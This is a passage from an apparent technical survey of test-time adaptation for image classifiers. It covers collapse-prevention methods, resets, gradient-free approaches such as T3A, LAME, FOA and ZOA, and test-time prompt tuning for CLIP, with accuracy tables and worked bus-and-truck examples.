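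1. Average the features of the images in the batch that the model assigns to the same class.
2. Take the vectors for absent classes from the stored bank.
3. Once the bank covers at least 100 classes, compute redundancy and inequity over these class vectors and include them in the update.
4. Refresh the stored vectors for the classes in the batch.

Each class's vector has equal weight in the average, however many images the class has. In a batch of 58 buses and 6 bicycles, the two classes count equally. The method stores features, so it needs no buffer of images. But like the balanced memories, it has the weakness of relying on predicted labels.

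Inequity resembles the diversity term that rewards a uniform average prediction, but it averages features before computing probabilities. With 1,000 classes and batches of 64, a uniform average prediction would give each class a total probability of only 0.064 across the batch, so no image could receive a confident prediction. Inequity allows every image to have a confident prediction as long as the average features are neutral.

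Niu and colleagues compared the diversity term with inequity by adding each to Tent on shuffled streams. The group-normalization network's accuracy was 25.1 percent with Tent alone, 38.2 percent with the diversity term and 48.9 percent with inequity. The transformer's accuracy was 47.9, 53.8 and 59.3 percent, respectively.

The next table compares the percent accuracy of SAR2 with that of earlier methods at level 5. ReCAP, another entropy method, also accounts for whether predictions are consistent in a local region around each image.

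| Network and stream | EATA | SAR | DeYO | ReCAP | SAR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GN, mixed | 38.1 | 38.3 | 38.6 | 41.5 | 43.3 |
| GN, single images | 36.5 | 34.5 | 44.4 | 46.4 | 53.8 |
| GN, sorted | 31.6 | 37.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 51.7 |
| ViT, mixed | 55.7 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| ViT, single images | 46.6 | 56.3 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 67.4 |
| ViT, sorted | 49.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 64.6 |

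SAR2 has the highest accuracy in every row, and its advantage is largest for the less stable ResNet. On defocus blur with sorted classes, SAR left that network's accuracy almost unchanged at 19.2 percent, while SAR2 raised it to 35.5 percent. The two penalties seem to help in different ways. Averaged over the transformer's three streams, accuracy was 57.1 percent with SAR alone, 62.8 percent with the redundancy penalty added, 61.1 percent with the inequity penalty added, and 64.4 percent with both.

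Some of the gain may come from SAR2's higher learning rates, which are 0.001 for the ResNet and 0.005 for the transformer, four and five times SAR's rates respectively. The penalties may make these rates safe, but the comparison doesn't show how SAR would perform at a higher rate. EATA's scores also need some caution, because the 2023 paper gives its entropy threshold as $0.1\ln1000$ and the 2025 paper as $0.4\ln1000$, yet both report the same results.

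SAR2 also took about twice as long as SAR, at 226 seconds for 50,000 images, because it computes the feature penalties on every image. A version that computes the penalties only on selected images took 163 seconds, with slightly lower accuracy.

### ZeroSiam's asymmetric branches

*ZeroSiam* (2025) tries to prevent collapse by changing the network's structure. It makes two predictions from the same features. In one branch, the features go straight to the classifier, and in the other, they first pass through a small trainable layer called a predictor. The method minimizes the entropy of the predictor branch's output and penalizes disagreement between the two branches. It stops the gradient on the direct branch, so that branch serves as a target the loss can't pull toward the other one.

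If the predictor starts to shift its outputs for every image toward "bus" while the direct branch still separates buses from bicycles, their predictions differ and the penalty counteracts the shift. If both branches received the same gradient, they could move toward "bus" together.

This doesn't rule out collapse in principle, because the branches share the same features. If those features became identical for every image, both branches could give the same confident answer, with zero entropy and no disagreement. So the asymmetry must work by changing how the parameters move during adaptation. SAR2's inequity penalty, by contrast, would stay high for a model that always predicts "bus".

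### Triggered and scheduled resets

Resetting the model is the simplest guard and needs no new loss. The main choice is when to reset. SAR resets when entropy becomes unusually low, so it keeps useful updates until then. But some failures don't produce unusually low entropy. On elastic distortion with sorted classes, the group-normalization network was only 9.2 percent accurate both with and without the reset, half its unadapted accuracy.

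A reset also can't make an unstable update rule like Tent's safe, because Tent starts again from the same biased model and can collapse in the same way. When Niu and colleagues added SAR's reset to Tent on test data sorted by class, the group-normalization network's average accuracy rose from 22.0 to 26.1 percent, but the network reached 30.6 percent without any adaptation. In fog, the reset raised accuracy only from 1.8 to 8.9 percent.

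RDumb, which Press, Schneider and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead restores the source model every 1,000 steps, regardless of entropy, and uses EATA-style sample selection between resets. The resets limit how long any failure can last, including one that an entropy trigger would miss. They also discard good updates, so the model has to relearn the same correction each time.

The right reset interval depends on how fast a model fails. With batches of 64, one ImageNet-C corruption at one severity gives 782 steps, so a 1,000-step schedule would never reset the model, but the group-normalization network began to collapse after about 120 steps. An interval short enough to protect that network would reset a stable model many times for no benefit. In Press and colleagues' later runs of 50,000 steps, accuracy also peaked at different times on different datasets, so no single interval would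 suit them all.

Maharana and colleagues list parameter restoration as one of the main approaches to continual adaptation, although their formal definition of the problem allows no model reset. The operator of a deployed camera has no reason to accept that restriction. The original scales and shifts take up little memory, and the operator can restore them both on a schedule and when a trigger fires. A sensible trigger would use the share of predictions in each class as well as entropy, because a model that suddenly labels nearly everything a bus may be collapsing before its average entropy looks suspicious. The threshold has to allow for real traffic, since a bus depot at closing time could produce the same pattern.

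## Adapting without backpropagation

Tent and SAR need a backward pass through most of the network, and many deployed classifiers can't perform one. Recomputing normalization statistics avoids gradients but works only with batch normalization, which most transformers lack. Other gradient-free methods change the final classifier, the output probabilities or the input.

### Why gradients may be unavailable

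Memory is a common obstacle to backpropagation at test time. During an ordinary forward pass, a device can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but backpropagation requires it to keep many of them until the backward pass. Niu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation with Only Forward Passes*, measured memory use with ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer. Without adaptation, it used 346 MB for one image and 819 MB for a batch of 64. With Tent, it used 426 MB and 5,165 MB. Each additional image therefore took about 7.5 MB without adaptation and 75 MB with Tent.

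Quantization is another obstacle to backpropagation. Developers often round a model's weights and activations from 32 bits to 8 or fewer to make the model smaller and faster. If the permitted values are 0.01 apart, weights of 0.121 and 0.124 both become 0.12. A small change in a weight then usually doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Training software can substitute an approximate derivative, but software built only for inference may have no backward pass.

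Some specialized chips fix the weights in hardware, so no method can update them. In the most restricted case, an operator sends images to someone else's model and receives only its predictions. Liang and colleagues describe methods for such black-box models that adjust the predictions using general assumptions about how predictions are structured.

### Time and energy on small devices

In *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices*, Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2022) tested adaptation on three small computers: the processor of an Ultra96 FPGA board with 2 GB of memory, a Raspberry Pi 4 with 8 GB, and an Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX with a small GPU and 8 GB. The table shows the time and energy a Wide ResNet needed for 50 CIFAR-10-C images.

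| Method | Error | FPGA board | Raspberry Pi | Jetson GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.26% | 3.58 s, 4.47 J | 2.04 s, 5.04 J | 0.10 s, 1.02 J |
| Recomputed statistics | 15.21% | 3.95 s, 4.93 J | 2.59 s, 5.95 J | 0.31 s, 2.96 J |
| Tent | 12.37% | 13.35 s, 14.35 J | 7.97 s, 19.12 J | 0.82 s, 7.96 J |

(Bhardwaj and colleagues also give 2.4 seconds for the unadapted network on the Raspberry Pi.)

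Recomputing the statistics added little to the running time on the two slower devices but tripled it on the Jetson. The slowdown was even greater for MobileNet-V2, a network for low-power devices with unusually many normalization parameters. On the Jetson, MobileNet-V2 took 0.07 seconds to process 50 images without adaptation, 0.58 with recomputed statistics and 1.63 with Tent.

A small model can still need a lot of memory to adapt. The ResNeXt in this benchmark takes up only 26 MB, but Tent needed 3.12 GB for a batch of 100 and 5.1 GB for a batch of 200. Neither batch fitted on the FPGA board, and the larger one also failed on the Jetson's GPU. Stored activations must account for most of this memory. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute it to the network's 25,216 scales and shifts, but those take up only about 0.1 MB as 32-bit numbers.

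These measurements are for images of 32 by 32 pixels. A 224 by 224 image, a common input size for ImageNet models, has 49 times as many pixels, so a roadside camera would process far fewer images of that size per second on the same hardware.

### T3A and new class templates

The last layer of a classifier usually scores class $k$ by the dot product $z\cdot\omega_k$, where $z$ is the image's feature vector and $\omega_k$ is the class's weight vector. The weights act as a template for the class. Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, replace these templates with averages of test features. Their method, T3A, works as follows:

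1. Start a support set for each class with its source template, scaled to length 1.
2. Classify each new image with the *original* classifier, and add the image's feature vector, also scaled to length 1, to the predicted class's set.
3. Keep only the $M$ vectors with the lowest prediction entropy in each set.
4. Average each set to get a new template $c_k$, and predict the class with the highest $z\cdot c_k$.

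Suppose the features have two dimensions, the bus template points at 0° and the truck template at 90°, and $M=3$. Fog turns bus features toward the truck template, so the original classifier labels a bus at 50° as a truck. The bus set already contains two foggy buses at 30° and 40°, and the truck set contains two trucks at 80° and 85°. The new image joins the truck set, but the filter removes it because it has the highest entropy there. The averaged templates are about (0.88, 0.38) for buses and (0.09, 0.99) for trucks. The image now scores 0.86 for "bus" and 0.82 for "truck", so the adapted classifier correctly labels it a bus.

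T3A always uses the original classifier to assign images to the sets, so the adjusted classifier's mistakes can't affect later updates. This protects T3A from the runaway collapse seen with Tent. But if fog makes the original classifier label most bicycles as pedestrians, the pedestrian template will move toward bicycles.

Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A on four benchmarks that train a model on some kinds of images or locations and test it on another. T3A raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 68.6 to 70.1 percent, and it improved accuracy for each of ten architectures by 0.6 to 2.2 points. For a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, average accuracy was 67.8 percent without adaptation, 68.0 with Tent and 68.5 with T3A. But on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, T3A lowered that network's accuracy from 45.8 to 44.6 percent.

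A better final classifier could raise accuracy much more than T3A does. When Iwasawa and Matsuo used target labels to retrain only the final layer, average accuracy on one benchmark rose from 72.5 to 82.9 percent, close to the 84.7 percent they got by retraining the whole network. The features therefore contained useful information that the source classifier didn't use. T3A recovers only part of it because it relies on predicted labels. It also has little data to average for each class when there are many classes. On ImageNet-C, with 1,000 classes and 50 images of each per corruption, Niu and colleagues found that T3A raised ViT-Base's accuracy only from 55.5 to 56.9 percent. Some later methods for vision-language models also keep a cache of test features.

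### LAME and agreement between similar images

LAME, introduced by Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, leaves the whole network unchanged and corrects the predictions for one batch at a time. Let $q_i$ be the model's probabilities for image $i$ and $\tilde z_i$ the corrected probabilities. LAME minimizes

$$\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(\tilde z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,\tilde z_i^\top\tilde z_j,$$

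with each $\tilde z_i$ summing to 1. The first term keeps each prediction near the model's own. The second rewards agreement between similar images. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of image $j$ in feature space, and 0 otherwise. Boudiaf and colleagues chose $k$ from 1, 3 and 5.

To minimize this, they replace the second term with a linear approximation at the current solution. Each image then has its own simple update for class $c$:

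$$\tilde z_{ic}^{\,\text{new}}=\frac{q_{ic}\,\exp\big(\sum_j w_{ij}\tilde z_{jc}\big)}{\sum_{c'}q_{ic'}\,\exp\big(\sum_j w_{ij}\tilde z_{jc'}\big)}.$$

Strictly, the linear approximation puts a factor of 2 in the exponents, which is equivalent to doubling the weights. The method repeats the update until the probabilities stop changing. Boudiaf and colleagues prove convergence for positive semidefinite weight matrices, but a nearest-neighbor matrix doesn't always have that property.

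Suppose three consecutive frames show the same vehicle, and each frame is a neighbor of the other two. The model gives "bus" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with the rest going to "truck". For the third frame, its neighbors' probabilities sum to 1.7 for "bus" and 0.3 for "truck", so the corrected probability of "bus" is

$$\frac{0.4\,e^{1.7}}{0.4\,e^{1.7}+0.6\,e^{0.3}}=\frac{2.19}{2.19+0.81}=0.73.$$

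| Frame | Original probability of "bus" | After one update | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

If the third frame showed a truck, the same calculation would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The first term also limits the neighbors' influence. Two neighbors can multiply the odds by at most $e^2\approx7.4$, so they couldn't change the third frame's label to "bus" if the model had given "truck" a probability of 0.95.

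Boudiaf and colleagues tested LAME on four shuffled streams and three correlated ones, using the settings they had chosen on separate data. ResNet-50's average accuracy was 52.1 percent without adaptation, 49.7 with Tent and 55.7 with LAME. For a vision transformer, the corresponding averages were 67.7, 54.0 and 71.2 percent. Tent was also much more sensitive to its settings. In their validation tests, settings chosen for one stream could lower accuracy on another by as much as 66 points compared with no adaptation.

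LAME's gains came mainly from the correlated streams, where accuracy rose by an average of 6.7 points. The largest gain was 15 points on ImageNetV2, with the images grouped by class. The other two correlated streams came from video, so they must have gained only about 2.5 points on average. A camera operator could probably expect a gain closer to that.

On shuffled streams with balanced classes, LAME was up to about half a point worse than no adaptation. In a random batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes, an image has about a 6 percent chance of sharing its class with another image in the batch. Its nearest neighbors therefore usually belong to other classes, and making their predictions agree introduces errors. Niu and colleagues found a larger loss on shuffled ImageNet-C images, where LAME lowered ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.5 to 54.1 percent.

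LAME carries nothing from one batch to the next, so it can't collapse over time, but it also can't learn from earlier batches, even after an hour of fog. It needs feature vectors to find the neighbors, so an operator who receives only class probabilities can't use it in this form.

### FOA and searching for a prompt

A prompt here is a set of extra vectors that a transformer processes along with an image's tokens. Niu and colleagues' method, forward-optimization adaptation (FOA), adds a prompt of three vectors before the first layer and searches for useful values without gradients. For ViT-Base, whose tokens have 768 dimensions, the search covers 2,304 numbers.

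FOA uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which keeps a normal distribution over possible prompts. For each batch, it does the following:

1. Sample 28 candidate prompts from the distribution.
2. Run the batch through the network once with each candidate, and score the results.
3. Output the predictions from the candidate with the best score.
4. Update the distribution's mean, covariance and step size to favor the better candidates.

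The score, for which lower is better, combines prediction entropy with the distance from source feature statistics:

$$\sum_{x}H(p(x))+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\Big(\lVert\mu_\ell-\mu_\ell^S\rVert+\lVert\sigma_\ell-\sigma_\ell^S\rVert\Big).$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the batch's mean and standard deviation at layer $\ell$ for the class token, whose final vector the classifier uses. The superscript $S$ marks source values. For batches of 64 ImageNet-C images, $\lambda$ is 0.4.

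FOA also shifts the final features $e$ directly:

$$e\leftarrow e+(\mu^S-\bar\mu),$$

where $\bar\mu$ is a running average of test features. This corrects only the mean at a single layer, but it costs almost nothing.

FOA therefore needs source statistics, but not labels or the full training set. Niu and colleagues found that 32 unlabeled source images were enough for stable results. For the roadside camera, a few dozen varied frames from clear days might work.

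On severely corrupted ImageNet-C images, FOA raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 55.5 to 66.3 percent, compared with 59.6 percent for Tent and 62.7 for SAR. Most of the gain came from matching the source statistics. Searching for prompts that minimized only entropy reduced accuracy to 44.9 percent. Minimizing only the distance from the source statistics gave 63.4 percent, combining the two gave 65.4, and adding the activation shift gave 66.3.

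The choice of score matters more than the evolution strategy. When Niu and colleagues minimized the same score by gradient descent on the normalization layers, accuracy reached 70.5 percent. FOA's advantage over Tent therefore doesn't show that searching without gradients is better. An operator who can run backpropagation and has a few source images should probably use both.

FOA was less successful elsewhere. Its accuracy averaged 63.0 percent over ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and a set of sketches, almost the same as Tent's 62.7. On ImageNet-C images sorted by class, accuracy fell to 62.1 percent, probably because a batch with few classes should have different feature statistics from the source data. FOA also works less well with convolutional networks, which have no token sequence to extend. On images with severe Gaussian noise, an adapted version of FOA raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 22.6 percent,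 compared with 16.0 for recomputed statistics and 29.4 for Tent.

### Quantized models and zeroth-order gradients

The next table shows Niu and colleagues' results, as percent accuracy, for quantized versions of ViT-Base on the same images.

| Method | 32-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.5 | 54.1 | 47.7 |
| T3A | 56.9 | 55.1 | 45.4 |
| FOA | 66.3 | 63.5 | 55.8 |

Niu and colleagues emphasize that FOA with an 8-bit model is more accurate than Tent with a 32-bit one, at 63.5 percent against 59.6. But that lead depends on fog, where Tent's accuracy collapsed to 2.3 percent and 8-bit FOA reached 72.4. Averaged over the other 14 corruptions, Tent is slightly ahead, at 63.7 percent against 62.9. Niu and colleagues also claim that 8-bit FOA uses up to 24 times less memory than Tent, but they assume that an 8-bit model needs a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one. With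 both methods at 32 bits, they measured a saving of about sixfold.

Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, show that quantized models lose more accuracy under shift than full-precision ones. For linear models with squared error, they prove that quantization adds a loss on shifted inputs proportional to $1/2^{2n}$, where $n$ is the number of bits. Going from 8 bits to 6 would multiply the added loss by 16. The proof doesn't compare shifted inputs with clean ones, but in their measurements on ViT-Base, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy widened as the number of bits fell.

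Their method, ZOA, needs only two forward passes per image. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of its candidates, so a comparison between two of them provides very little information. ZOA instead uses the size of the difference in loss to estimate a gradient. It adds a small random perturbation $c\,\epsilon$ to the parameters $\theta$ and computes

$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(\theta+c\,\epsilon)-L(\theta)}{c\,\epsilon_i}$$

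for each parameter $i$. Suppose there are two parameters, the true gradient is $(3,4)$, and each $\epsilon_i$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. If both signs agree, the estimate is about $(7,7)$. If they differ, it is about $(-1,1)$. The average is $(3,4)$, so the estimate is right on average but very noisy for any single step.

To make better use of these noisy steps, ZOA stores the parameter changes it learned under earlier conditions and learns how to combine them with new ones. A camera's classifier could then reuse an earlier correction when fog returns. ZOA removes redundant entries when the store grows too large. Deng and colleagues report a 5.0 percent improvement over FOA on ImageNet-C with a 6-bit ViT-Base. Unlike FOA, ZOA changes parameters inside the network, so it can't run on a chip where all of them are fixed.

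### Passes, memory and accuracy compared

Niu and colleagues timed several methods on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU. The table gives the time and peak memory for 50,000 ImageNet-C images with the 32-bit ViT-Base, along with average accuracy at the highest severity. "Activation shift" is FOA's feature correction without any prompt.

| Method | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image | Time | Memory | Accuracy |
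|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 0 | 119 s | 819 MB | 55.5% |
| T3A | 1 | 0 | 235 s | 957 MB | 56.9% |
| Activation shift | 1 | 0 | 120 s | 821 MB | 59.1% |
| FOA, 2 prompts | 2 | 0 | 255 s | 830 MB | 59.6% |
| FOA, 6 prompts | 6 | 0 | 740 s | 830 MB | 62.7% |
| FOA, 28 prompts | 28 | 0 | 3,386 s | 832 MB | 66.3% |
| Tent | 1 | 1 | 259 s | 5,165 MB | 59.6% |
| SAR | 1–2 | 0–2 | 517 s | 5,166 MB | 62.7% |

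FOA saves memory but not time. With 28 prompts, it took about 68 milliseconds per image, so even a desktop GPU could process only about 15 frames per second. With six prompts, it matched SAR's accuracy with less than a sixth of the memory but took over 40 percent longer. The activation shift offers the best trade-off in the table, gaining 3.6 points for one extra second. Searching with two prompts added only another half point.

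Iwasawa and Matsuo describe T3A's extra computation as negligible, but here T3A nearly doubled the running time. Updating support sets for 1,000 classes may take much longer than it did in their tests, which had at most 65.

Boudiaf and colleagues found that LAME took about half as long as Tent and used about half as much memory. Part of the time difference arises because they ran a second forward pass after each Tent update. By default, Tent predicts before updating and doesn't need that pass.

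### Errors that output correction cannot repair

If fog gives images of a bus and a truck the same final feature vector, no new set of class templates can separate them. LAME can't either, because they have the same original probabilities and the same neighbors. Methods that act earlier in the network can change the features before the difference between the two images is lost.

The difference can be large when contrast is reduced. On such images, ViT-Base was 32.6 percent accurate without adaptation, 24.7 percent with LAME, 38.3 percent with T3A, 67.4 percent with Tent and 67.7 percent with FOA. The images therefore still contained enough information to classify most of them correctly, but T3A and LAME couldn't extract it from the unadapted network's final features.

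Information from outside the image can sometimes help. Kim and colleagues' 2026 order-aware method also changes only the outputs, but it can classify two identical feature vectors differently if different classes came before them. Boudiaf and colleagues expect combining output correction with changes to the network to work in a wider range of conditions. Such combinations need testing, since adding Tent to Kim and colleagues' method reduced its average gain.

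## Prompt tuning at test time for vision-language models

The classifiers discussed so far have a fixed list of classes and a learned weight vector for each one. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, computes its class vectors from text instead. A user can add a class by typing its name, and an adaptation method can change the whole classifier by changing the words around the class names.

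### Classification with text descriptions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a sentence into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on pairs of images and captions, so that an image's vector lies close to the vector of its own caption. To classify a photograph, CLIP puts every class name into a template, such as "a photo of a bus", and compares the resulting text vectors with the image vector. If $v$ is the image vector and $t_k$ the text vector for class $k$, both scaled to length 1, the class probabilities are

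$$p_k=\frac{e^{s\,v\cdot t_k}}{\sum_j e^{s\,v\cdot t_j}}.$$

The learned constant $s$ is about 100, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If an image has a similarity of 0.26 to the bus description and 0.25 to the truck description, the logits are 26 and 25, and "bus" gets a probability of 73 percent.

A learned prompt replaces the template's words with trainable numbers. The text encoder represents "a photo of a" as four tokens of 512 numbers each, so there are 2,048 numbers to adjust. The tokens for the class names stay fixed. The trainable numbers can serve the same purpose as the scale and shift parameters in Tent. There are few of them, all classes share them, and adjusting them leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

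Normalization scales and shifts change an image's features, while a text prompt changes only the class vectors that the image vector is compared with. A text prompt therefore can't separate images with identical vectors, and neither can T3A's templates. FOA's prompts, however, change the image features themselves.

Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, compared tuning four sets of parameters on a single test image: the whole model, the image encoder, the text encoder and the prompt. They searched for the best learning rate and number of steps for each. Tuning the prompt raised accuracy most, and tuning the image encoder did worst, which they attributed to damage to the pretrained features.

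### TPT step by step

Shu and colleagues' method, TPT (test-time prompt tuning), starts from "a photo of a" and does the following for each image:

1. Create 63 random crops, resize them and add the original image, for a total of 64 views.
2. Classify every view and compute its prediction entropy.
3. Keep the 10 percent of views with the lowest entropy, which is about six.
4. Average their predictions and take one gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of the average.
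5. Classify the original image with the new prompt.
6. Restore the original prompt.

If $S$ is the set of retained views and $\theta$ the prompt, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=H(\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}p_\theta(x_i).$$

This is the marginal entropy that MEMO minimizes, but TPT adds the selection of views and tunes only the prompt.

An example of the selection and averaging uses four views of a bus in fog and two classes, and keeps half of the views instead of a tenth.

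| View | Probability of "bus" | Entropy | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.45 | 0.688 | no |
| Crop of the front | 0.90 | 0.325 | yes |
| Crop of the windows | 0.80 | 0.500 | yes |
| Crop of the roadside | 0.30 | 0.611 | no |

Before adaptation, CLIP labels the original image as a truck. The two retained views give "bus" an average probability of 0.85, with a marginal entropy of 0.42. Lowering that entropy moves the class vectors so that "bus" scores higher relative to "truck". If the step also raises the "bus" logit by 0.3 relative to the "truck" logit for the original image, its probability of "bus" rises from 0.45 to about 0.52, and CLIP labels it correctly.

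The table shows the percent accuracy that Shu and colleagues reported for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder. The second row averages 80 hand-written templates. CoOp learns a prompt from 16 labeled ImageNet images per class before deployment. The last column averages accuracy over ten datasets, most of which have closely related classes, such as flower species or aircraft types.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | Ten other datasets |
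|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template | 66.7 | 47.9 | 60.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 | 63.6 |
| 80 templates | 68.3 | 49.9 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 48.2 | 64.6 |
| CoOp | 71.5 | 49.7 | 64.2 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 63.9 |
| TPT | 69.0 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 47.9 | 65.1 |

TPT improves on the single template in every column, by 6.9 points on ImageNet-A and by 1.5 to 3.1 points elsewhere. Its advantage over the 80 templates is much smaller, averaging only about 0.3 points across the ImageNet sets when ImageNet-A is left out. The 80 templates also add almost nothing to the running time, because an operator can compute and average the text vectors once, before the first image arrives.

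TPT can improve a prompt already trained on labeled data. Applying it to CoOp's prompt raised average accuracy on the five ImageNet sets from 61.7 to 65.0 percent.

Shu and colleagues also measured how much selecting views contributes, using a ResNet-50 image encoder. Average accuracy on the ImageNet sets was 44.2 percent for plain CLIP, 45.9 percent with tuning on all 64 views, and 47.3 percent with tuning on only the selected views. Eight views were enough for a gain of more than 2 points, and going beyond 64 added little. A second gradient step added only 0.4 points.

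### ZERO and the case for voting

Farina, Franchi and colleagues argue in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) that the gradient step is unnecessary. Their method, ZERO, creates the views and keeps the most confident ones, as TPT does. Each retained view then counts as one vote for its most likely class, and ZERO predicts the class with the most votes. The name refers to a softmax temperature of zero, which turns each prediction into a single vote. In the bus example, both retained views vote for "bus", so ZERO gives the right answer without changing the prompt. In the terms of Niu and colleagues' 2026 survey, TPT learns because it changes the model's state, while ZERO only uses more computation on the same model.

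The first part of their argument is that minimizing the marginal entropy rarely changes which class the average prediction favors. Let $\hat c$ be that class, and let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which the update lowers view $i$'s probability of $\hat c$. Farina and colleagues state that if the update minimizes the entropy of $\bar p$ and

$$\bar p(\hat c)>\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i,$$

then $\hat c$ remains the top class.

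This condition does not guarantee that the top class stays the same after an update. The right-hand side is the total fall in $\bar p(\hat c)$, so the inequality only requires $\bar p(\hat c)$ to remain above zero, which is true of any softmax output. For example, if an update changes the average prediction from (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) to (0.40, 0.43, 0.17), the entropy falls from 1.048 to 1.031 and the inequality holds, but the top class changes. The condition would guarantee the same top class if minimization continued until one class had all the probability, but TPT takes a single step.

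With only two classes, a sufficiently small descent step can't change the top class, because the entropy falls only if the larger probability rises. With more classes, the evidence for the claim is mainly empirical. Farina and colleagues report that entropy minimization largely left the average's top class unchanged on ImageNet and the four variants in the table above.

Even if the average favors the same label before and after the update, the step can still help, because TPT takes its final answer from the original image. In the bus example, the average favored "bus" both times, but the original image's label changed from "truck" to "bus". The step moves the original prediction toward what the confident views already agree on. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) makes this the explicit goal by replacing the entropy loss with one that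 fits the original view's prediction to a target built from the other views.

The second part of the argument explains why the average should be the better classifier. Suppose there are two classes and $N$ independent views, each misclassified with probability $\epsilon$. The majority is wrong with probability

$$\sum_{k=\lfloor N/2\rfloor+1}^{N}\binom{N}{k}\epsilon^k(1-\epsilon)^{N-k},$$

which falls as $N$ grows if $\epsilon$ is below one half. With seven views and $\epsilon=0.3$, the majority is wrong only 12.6 percent of the time.

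However, crops of one photograph aren't independent. Suppose fog hides the bus completely in 20 percent of images, so the classifier gets every crop of those images wrong, and it gets each crop of the remaining images wrong independently 12.5 percent of the time. The error for a single view is again 30 percent, but the majority of seven is now wrong 20.5 percent of the time. Farina and colleagues didn't test this case when they checked the formula, because they averaged predictions over *different* photographs of the same class, which are much closer to independent.

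The argument also depends on CLIP's confidence matching its accuracy, so that averaging probabilities works like counting votes. Farina and colleagues found that CLIP becomes overconfident on altered views, so they count votes directly. This prevents one very confident view from outweighing several others, but their method still uses confidence to select which views to count.

### Which views to trust

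Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, measured how much each stage contributed on ImageNet-A while holding the other stages fixed. Selecting views added 18.94 percentage points, and averaging their predictions added 2.13. The gradient step changed the result by −0.03 points, no different from making no update.

Entropy selection reached 59.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet-A, so accuracy without it must have been about 41 percent, below the 48 percent that plain CLIP gets from the whole image. Part of the gain from selection therefore comes from discarding bad crops that the method itself created. The 59.6 percent is still well above the 54.8 percent that Shu and colleagues report for TPT, although Sukumar and Thayasiyam used a sample of 2,000 images per dataset and their own implementation of the shared procedure.

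They also derive the gradient that the retained views send to the prompt. For view $j$ and class $c$, with $N$ retained views,

$$\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial z_{jc}}=-\frac1N\sum_{c'}p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}\log\frac{\bar p_c}{\bar p_{c'}}.$$

The product $p_{jc}\,p_{jc'}$ is large only if both classes have substantial probability for that view. In the bus example, it is 0.09 for the crop of the front and 0.16 for the crop of the windows, but it would be only 0.0099 for a view where "bus" had probability 0.99. Keeping the most confident views therefore keeps those with the weakest gradients.

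A small gradient doesn't by itself make the update small, because TPT restarts its optimizer for every image, and the first step of an Adam-type optimizer moves each parameter by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore present the formula as an explanation of their measurement, not as proof that the step has no effect.

The selection step could be much better, because a confident view may show the wrong object. Suppose the roadside crop in the example had contained part of a parked truck and given "truck" a probability of 0.97. Its entropy would be 0.135, the lowest of the four, so the method would keep it along with the crop of the front. The average probability of "bus" would then be 0.465, and the answer would be wrong, even though the crop of the windows favored "bus".

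Sukumar and Thayasiyam found that in 49 to 73 percent of errors, at least one of the 64 views had the correct answer. To test whether low entropy identifies such views, they measured how often a correct view has lower entropy than an incorrect one. Over all images, it did 79 percent of the time with a vision transformer and 74 percent with a ResNet-50. On the errors that a better selection could fix, the rate was about 50 percent for both models, no better than chance.

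Those errors are by definition images on which confident views had failed, so the low accuracy of entropy selection might be an artifact of how the images were chosen. To rule this out, a control experiment used half of the views to identify the errors and the other half to score entropy, and the result did not change. On these images, entropy selection was 20.2 percent accurate, random selection 17.2 percent, and selection using the true labels 84.0 percent.

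In the remaining 27 to 51 percent of errors, all 64 views were wrong, which confirms that the views depend strongly on each other. If they were independent and each were wrong 90 percent of the time, all 64 would be wrong for about one image in a thousand.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam tried an alternative signal, the size of each crop, which is already available to the software. Ranking views by a mixture of entropy and crop area raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2 to 64.2 percent and helped on 14 of them. A different entropy formula, Tsallis entropy, reached 63.6 percent without crop area, and combining it with crop area brought little further gain.

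Someone without labels couldn't reproduce this result exactly. Sukumar and Thayasiyam chose the mixture and the number of retained views using accuracy on labeled images, but they didn't tune the standard rule. They also say that the measurement for predicting which datasets will benefit needs no labels, but it compares correct views with incorrect ones, which requires labels.

### Stored statistics and cached features

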